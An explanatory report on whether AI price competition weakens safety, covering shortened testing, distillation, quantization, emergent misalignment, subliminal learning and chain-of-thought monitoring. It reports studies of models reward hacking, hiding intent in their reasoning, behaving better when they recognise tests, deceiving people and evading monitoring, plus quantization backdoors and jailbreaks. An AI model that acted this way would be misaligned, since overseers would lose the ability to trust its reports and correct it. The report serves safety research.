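In the model, going from two teams to three lowers the safety level by a third, so an open developer that joins the race makes it more dangerous even if it turns out to be last. A two-team race is still safer on average when the teams can't see each other's capabilities. The expected lead between two teams is μ/3, so safety would average μ/(3e) if they could see each other's capabilities, compared with μ/(2e) if they couldn't, as long as neither formula reaches its maximum. This result counts against publishing loss curves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, though the model leaves out the main purpose of those curves, which was to help developers agree on limits.

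The model also makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that precautions bring no commercial benefit, and that only the winner's AI can cause harm. In practice, developers release new AI systems every few months, and customers may avoid a company whose agents misbehave. Amodei argues that safety can help a company compete. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of Anthropic's own strategy, but it identifies a commercial benefit that the model leaves out.

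### Have developers tested less?

There is good evidence that some tests have become shorter. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

The rush began before R1, however. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week before the model's launch that May, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. Competition seems to have shortened tests, but there is no good evidence that efficient open models were the reason.

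Developers' safety policies also allow them to respond to competition. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception. In February 2026, the company went further and dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were moving ahead so fast.

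These documents are the strongest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. They refer to competitors in general, so a closed rival could trigger such a clause as easily as an open one. But an open model without safeguards would pose a particular problem, because its developer can't recall downloaded copies.

Outside testing did not visibly decline during the price war of 2026. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 went through extensive alignment tests and evaluations by outside organisations before its release. OpenAI published plans for more work with independent evaluators on the same day, according to 华尔街见闻. Neither statement shows how long the tests took or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

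Open developers have strong reasons to release quickly, but they do take some precautions. DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of R1 with the *Nature* article, eight months after the model became available to download. Before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity data from two stages of training to make the model safer. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%, which is still high.

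### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

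Anthropic acted alone, less than four weeks after the release of the strongest open model yet. This is the best evidence against the simple view that cheap rivals force leaders to hurry. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing for its stock market listing that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 45% of Raschka's 93-day figure for the public lead over the best open model.

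But the delay applies to the start of training. It doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells or guarantee longer testing of the next one once it is finished. Outsiders also know the original schedule only from the company. And Anthropic could afford to wait because it had just raised $81 billion. A developer with thin margins and less money might have gone ahead, so the price war could still reduce caution later.

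How much longer a leader could wait is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research, and that this advantage would survive a slowdown. On this view, an open model's small lag in benchmark scores is a poor reason to hurry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that because this is far longer than the American lead, it would probably require an agreement with China. A two-year slowdown would be nearly eight times as long as the lead Raschka measured, so followers would have plenty of time to overtake the leader unless they slowed down too.

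## Are smaller, distilled or compressed models less safe?

Price competition moves work to small models. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic recommends it for customer support, web browsing and coding subtasks that a larger model delegates (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). Many companies cut costs further by distilling or quantizing a model themselves.

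A model can be safe in three senses. It can refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon. It can resist manipulation, either by users who disguise a harmful request (a jailbreak) or by commands hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection). And it can pursue its user's actual goal without deceiving the user, cheating or exceeding its permissions. Researchers call failures of this third kind misalignment.

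A model can do well on one safety measure and badly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, though in some cases it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. It also had the best score to date on the company's main test for misalignment, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

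### Do smaller models behave worse?

The most direct evidence on size comes from four Claude models that entered post-training together. Anthropic's automated audit puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios and rates its misaligned behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarises an earlier version of the test, describes a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower is better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the smallest pretrained base, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the largest.

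The four scores span only 0.52 points and would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. So the pattern suggests that size has an effect but doesn't establish it.

Kaplan published the scores in a reply to OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss. Under such limits, developers might take a smaller, cheaper base model and add capability with very heavy RL, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route. In Anthropic's experience, a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training, while RL can teach a model to chase scores. The company runs thousands of RL environments (automatically scored tasks), and heavy training can amplify a mistake in any of them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

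More RL gives the model more chances to find a flaw in the grading. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up a way to get full marks without doing the task. The chance that the model has found it is 6% after 640 attempts and 99.8% after 64,000.

A weak base model can make the problem worse. Many RL methods reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a model solves 10% of the problems, a cheat that earns full marks is 0.9 above the average. If it solves 80%, the same cheat is only 0.2 above, so training reinforces it much less. But a stronger model may also be better at finding cheats.

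A proper test of Kaplan's argument would be to train a small base model with heavy RL and a large one with light RL to the same capability, then compare their behaviour. The four Claude models differ in capability as well as size, so they don't allow that comparison. Kaplan also accepts that larger base models have the drawback of being able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

#### Did Fable 5.2 know it was being tested?

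Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives some idea of how much this could matter. It cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which came out alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse.

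*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempted models to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

If Fable 5.2 recognised tests about as often as Mythos 5.2, and recognising tests had no effect on Haiku 5.5's score, then an improvement of 1.2 points on the transcripts where Fable recognised a test would explain its whole lead over Haiku. Since peralice found no earlier model that scored better when it recognised a test, the difference between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence for an effect of size than Fable 5.2's score is.

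#### Evidence that points the other way

Small models don't always do worse. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reported that Haiku 4.5 compared favourably on many measures with the more expensive Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 5.5 has the worst misalignment score of the four newer models, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it resists prompt injection much better than before. A newer training method can evidently matter more than size.

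Bad training can also do more damage to large models than to small ones, as experiments with narrow fine-tuning show.

### What narrow training does to behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a small or mid-sized model for one job is a common way to avoid paying for a larger one. But training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that, when asked unrelated questions, it expressed a wish to harm people. They named this emergent misalignment.

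Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. An AI judge rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The measure of emergent misalignment is:

effect = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

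Any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, so subtracting the two scores helps isolate the effect of the insecure code. Given a prompt that began with a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship after training on secure code but described an armed confrontation after training on insecure code.

Only two of the 12 open models showed a significant effect in both training runs, and they were the only finished models with over 200 billion parameters. Across the two runs, the effect was 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three others showed a significant effect in only one run. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67.

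This is compatible with Kaplan's explanation. If large models generalise more from good training, they probably generalise more from bad training too. But size isn't the only factor, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same number of parameters and showed a significant effect in only one of its two runs. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment.

Stopping training earlier often prevented emergent misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and was still no more misaligned than its counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the developer could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the new skill. But better alignment may come with a higher training loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong runs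 with better general alignment at the same or lower training loss.

Training can cause misalignment even when the data isn't harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment in which training a model to exploit faulty scoring caused emergent misalignment, although the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) describes a similar result that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations unlike its training. A developer that uses heavy RL to make a small model good at coding therefore has to check how the model behaves outside coding, as well as the code it writes.

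### Do refusals survive distillation?

Distillation can make a student model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the teacher is well behaved and the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled ordinary instruction-following into student models that already refused harmful requests. Across several model families, the students got better at their tasks but also complied with more harmful requests.

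The likely reason is that when every training example is a harmless request followed by a helpful answer, training rewards compliance and never rewards refusal. The prompt template, which is the fixed text that software puts around a conversation to mark who is speaking, made the loss worse. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, so the size of the loss could differ when a developer updates the whole model.

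Distillation meant to improve safety can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to train student models to resist jailbreaks in several languages, but the students became easier to jailbreak. The paper hypothesizes three causes but doesn't separate their effects. Training on safe answers about sensitive topics, such as the history of wars, may make the student worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse. The student may also magnify the teacher's weaknesses, since jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. Finally, distillation may leave the student less certain on safety questions.

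Both results concern refusals and jailbreaks. They don't show that a distilled model pursues the wrong goals.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that do not appear in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

1. A prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
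2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Researchers make sure that the data contain no mention of the trait.
4. They train the student on the numbers and then ask it about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it loves cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Teachers can pass on misalignment in the same way, and the data can be code or chains of thought instead of numbers. Filtering out bad text is therefore not enough to protect the student.

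#### Why the starting model matters

The original experiments worked when teacher and student started from the same model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Suppose the teacher is the starting model plus a small change Δ to its parameters, which gives it the trait. On any text, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to imitate those outputs takes a step of:

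step = η × Jᵀ(JΔ)

Here η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by Δ, entry by entry, and adding up the results shows whether the two point in the same direction:

step · Δ = η × |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The argument doesn't apply if the student starts from different parameters, because its J is then different.

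The theory covers a single small step, and moving slightly towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the trait appears. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the alignment persists over many steps, but only in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

#### How strongly traits pass between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models, most with 160 million parameters. They trained teachers to favour an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how likely each student was to name that animal. Control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

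| Student compared with teacher | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

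The effect is therefore far stronger with a shared starting model, but it can occur without one. Every row has more successes than chance would produce. The small increases in the lower rows come only from runs that beat every control, so the typical effect there is even weaker.

To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies. These kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the 160-million-parameter models, but only 5% to 36% in models with 1 billion parameters. So part of the trait can pass through how often the teacher writes each number.

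Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the add-on (LoRA) parameters that most of these experiments train. But Tang and colleagues also produced it by updating every parameter of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns one fixed direction in its internal activations, which pushes all its answers towards the trait.

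#### Which distilled models are at risk?

DeepSeek trained other developers' models on R1's reasoning. Those models had different starting points from R1, so any hidden traits should have passed to them only weakly. The risk is greater when a developer trains several specialist models and distils them back into one, as DeepSeek did for V4, because the specialists and the final model probably share a starting point.

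These projects often use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. This method also transmits traits, and does so quickly. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used harmless data to compare three kinds of distillation from misaligned teachers, including on-policy distillation. It concluded that the teacher determines the direction of the change in the student's behaviour and the data determine its size.

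It is harder for developers to test for traits they don't already suspect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding and blocking such traits without specifying them in advance. The method relies on the idea that anything a teacher model writes carries its traits, whatever the subject. The paper also demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks.

### What quantization does to refusals

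*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six open models of up to about 7 billion parameters in eight quantized formats. The table counts the versions that most need attention, in which refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. The last column gives the largest change in the refusal rate in either direction. It uses a different way of counting refusals, so the two columns don't match exactly.

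| Format | Bits | Versions tested | Good quality but far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

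At 5 bits and above, almost nothing changed. At 4 bits, the effect depended on the compression method. Q4_K_M changed refusals very little, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after further checks. AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusals sharply in some models. The refusal rate of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while Mistral 7B's fell 16 and 12.

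One possible reason is that AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to determine which errors to minimize, so a sample with few harmful requests gives them little basis for preserving refusals. Q4_K_M also stores some sensitive parameters with more than 4 bits.

Kadadekar's results come from small models and single-turn English requests, so they may not apply to a frontier model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites less worrying results from earlier research, in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, and compression made some models refuse more often.

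#### Why the loss can be sudden

A refusal works like a threshold. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above zero, a harmful request scores 1, and rounding adds a random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model complies about 3 times in 100,000. The compliance rate rises to 2.3% at a standard deviation of 0.5 and 16% at 1. Small errors therefore have almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests, but the effect grows quickly as the errors get larger. Errors can also push harmless requests over the threshold, which would explain why some compressed models refuse more.

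Kadadekar's measurements partly fit this picture. Parameters associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But the internal direction that separates refusal from compliance stayed almost the same in every version, including those that had stopped refusing, so measuring it was a poor way to find the dangerous versions. They were easier to identify from their answers, which no longer began with the model's usual refusal phrases.

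Pruning could cause a similar loss, because a parameter that matters only for refusals will seem unimportant if the developer measures its importance using harmless text. An ordinary quality test would not reveal the mistake.

#### Repairing the loss

The simplest remedy is to use more bits or a format that does less damage. Developers can also repair safety during quantization. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the rounding in each layer so that the model's internal activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model that had lost refusals during fine-tuning. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches the model after quantization. Its tests include models quantized with harmful examples, or with just ten examples that encourage obedience.

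Developers could also make refusals more robust before anyone compresses the model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) points out that even random noise in the parameters can weaken safety behaviour, and proposes a training method to make that behaviour more robust. These methods restore or protect refusals, but they are not designed to repair a model that pursues the wrong goals.

### Testing the version people use

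A safety test of the original model is weak evidence about the safety of a version that someone has since distilled, fine-tuned or compressed. DeepSeek trained V4 to work with 4-bit experts, so it could test the model at the precision it released. But Moonshot's tests of the original Kimi K3 don't cover QuantTrio's 2-bit version. A company that rents access to an open model may not know which version it is getting.

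Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately built models that behave well at full precision and become harmful after quantization. This is possible because quantization rounds many values to the same number. With a scale of 0.2 in the 4-bit format described earlier, every parameter between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can train a harmful model and then move its parameters within such ranges until the full-precision version passes safety tests. The parameters still round to the same values, so the quantized model is still harmful.

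Checking refusals takes little effort. With 200 harmful requests, a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 78% is more than three times the standard error, so a company that ran this test would almost certainly notice the losses that Kadadekar found in AWQ and GPTQ versions of small Llama models. Detecting a fall of 2 percentage points would take about 2,000 requests.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection need tests of their own, and misaligned goals take the most work to check for. Anthropic's audit uses thousands of simulated scenarios, but Fable 5.2 may still have recognised many of them as tests. A company that compresses an open model to save money is unlikely to run an audit that large.

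## Does saving on reasoning make models harder to monitor?

Reading what a model writes while it works takes much less effort than a large audit, and developers can do it during real use as well as in tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual method, in which one frontier model checks another's actions and the reasoning behind them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

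Efforts to save compute could make models harder to monitor in three ways. Developers reward models for shorter reasoning and train base models that need fewer written steps, and some use designs that do more of the reasoning in internal activations instead of text.

### Why the chain of thought is worth reading

When models misbehave, their reasoning often shows it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. RL for reasoning usually scores only the result, so it doesn't reward models for making their reasoning look good. A monitor that spots a bad plan can block the action or pass it to a person.

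Hard tasks also force a model to write down intermediate results. In a Transformer, information moves only from the first layer to the last, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token. A model with 60 layers can therefore do roughly 60 steps in sequence before it has to write something, and a calculation with 600 dependent steps has to pass through the text about ten times.

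On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to, and training can change that tendency. Monitoring is therefore most reliable for harms that require long planning, such as sabotage that has to go unnoticed. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether all the most serious harms require that much reasoning.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text may not reveal what matters, because the written part may be harmless while the rest happens inside the model. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of how necessary the chain of thought is in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They tested the three lowest levels on hard prediction tasks and found monitoring failures at all three.

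### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Length penalties are already in use. The one Moonshot published in 2025 with its Kimi k1.5 model rewards a correct answer for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Korbak and colleagues warned that such penalties might make a model skip important reasoning steps.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this directly. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They used Moonshot's method, a second that cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, and a third that states a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it. They ran the third with three different targets, which gave 15 settings across the three models to compare with the originals.

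#### Does the reasoning still predict the model's answers?

The first test measured faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning reflects the way the model really decides. Other models saw one case, such as a patient's medical data, along with the tested model's answer. They then had to predict its answer for a similar patient, first without its reasoning and then with it:

faithfulness = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

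For the original Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised the share of correct predictions, a, from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 30% of the possible improvement.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the amount of shortening was a poor guide to the loss:

| Model | Method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
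| Qwen3-8B | Fixed cutoff | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Fixed cutoff | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B | Target length in the prompt | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |

Most of the loss came from the models answering less consistently. When asked to predict diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B said yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with a medium target length, it said yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic range, about half for the prediabetic range and a quarter for normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed that factor reliably, and a longer explanation wouldn't have fixed this.

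#### Can a monitor still see what influenced an answer?

The second test is more relevant to safety. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added something to the prompt that might sway the model, and a monitor then had to judge from the reasoning alone whether it had swayed the model. The score combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how rarely it raises a false alarm, and a perfect score is 1.

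When the influence was the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. In the other test, a sentence in a medical question suggested a wrong answer, for example by saying that most colleagues favoured it. Most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three with the shortest target, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Among the Qwen3-8B responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that 40% had ignored the suggestion, up from 6% for the original model.

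The drop depended on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length. Olmo3-7B trained to the shortest target still wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with the fixed cutoff, yet Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't pick one safe length for all models, but can compare the length of each model's reasoning with that of its earlier version.

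These results make moderate shortening look fairly safe for this kind of monitoring, but they come from small models answering single questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to include long agent tasks with hidden objectives, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete them reliably enough. Developers most need monitoring for agents on long tasks, and that case remains untested.

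Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

I = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and reasoning that removes that uncertainty provides the full bit. Monitorability improved in all three deliberately degraded models tested, including one that had lost it through compressed reasoning. The reward uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly train the model to satisfy one.

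### Penalties on what the reasoning contains

Penalizing what the reasoning contains is riskier than penalizing its length. In a 2025 experiment cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Baker and colleagues penalized signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) in the chain of thought. The models learned to hide their intent but kept reward hacking. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the models had improved.

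This penalty depended on the text's content, not its length, so a model could avoid it by leaving out any mention of the hack. A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token. At 0.00001 per token, leaving out a 20-token admission raises a model's reward by 0.0002. If a content penalty subtracted 0.5 for the same admission, the incentive to leave it out would be 2,500 times as strong.

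The experiment shows that reward pressure can change what a model writes without stopping the behaviour behind it, but not that a length penalty would teach a model to conceal reward hacking. A length penalty also puts pressure on the text, and sentences that don't help the model reach the right answer are easy to drop. The medical test suggests that this is a problem mainly when the text is shortened severely.

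Training pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't always do visible harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during RL, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, concluded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

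### Stronger models that need fewer written steps

Even without a length penalty, a better base model may write less because it can do more reasoning without writing it down. This affects every developer, since the main purpose of pretraining is to lower the loss.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that make models harder to monitor. The first is solving problems without written reasoning, and the second is controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. They found that models can do more without written reasoning as perplexity falls. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so it falls whenever the loss does. RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

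Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Developers also save compute by using model-generated data and RL to get strong reasoning out of small models. The findings suggest that these methods could make the reasoning less trustworthy even if nobody rewards brevity.

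draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. The post asks all frontier developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-reasoning time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in their data and design as well as their loss, so a correlation across released models can't show how much of the change comes from the loss alone.

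#### What the developers report

In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, but by September this had changed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the model followed instructions to control its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning also revealed less about its misbehaviour in OpenAI's standard tests.

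OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability, not to the model's design or direct pressure on its reasoning. AISI estimated Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at about 30 minutes, far longer than those of earlier GPT models, but warned that leaked test problems might have inflated the result.

In the same system card, OpenAI reports that monitors that read Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still worked well in most tests. OpenAI also found no sign that the model could hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task required it to write the reasoning out. The argument from necessity therefore still seems to hold for the hardest tasks, but the set of tasks that need written reasoning is getting smaller.

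Anthropic reports a similar trend. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which reports AISI's findings from testing frontier models before release, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

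### Designs that reason in numbers

Looped layers let a model do more sequential steps before it writes a token. A model with 60 layers that runs them twice can do about 120 steps, so a 600-step calculation has to pass through the text five times instead of ten. A more radical design would feed the model's internal numbers back into it as many times as needed, without turning them into words. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a model might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

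Small open models such as Inkling 2 Mini already use looping, and Astra reportedly does too. Korbak and colleagues cite only research work for the more radical design. Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without writing out the steps. OpenAI says Astra uses only a little looping and that it contributed little to the loss of monitorability. Outsiders can't check how much it contributed because they don't have a version of Astra without looping.

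Competition could make this worse, because if a looped model performs better with the same memory, a developer that avoids loops for safety reasons gives up an advantage. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Korbak and colleagues (2025), including Pachocki, asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design. According to Constantin, developers in the European Union report on this to the EU's AI Office under a code of practice.

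### Could cheaper and better monitors make up for it?

Some long reasoning does not help a monitor. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes models that can state their final answer early in the reasoning but keep writing redundant steps, which use extra compute and make the reasoning harder to interpret. The paper's method trains models to stop this without directly rewarding short answers, which may be safer than a plain length penalty. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also became more faithful after it was shortened by 65%, which is further evidence that shorter reasoning can be at least as informative.

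Cheap models also make it affordable to monitor every conversation. At OpenAI's list prices from autumn 2026, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.50 to generate with GPT-6 Astra and $0.001 to read with GPT-6 Luna. If a model misbehaves in 10 conversations, a developer that reads a random 1% of all conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the developer instead runs a monitor on every conversation, and the monitor catches only half of such cases, the chance of catching at least one is 99.9%. The 99.9% figure assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which they won't be if all 10 conversations leave out the same information.

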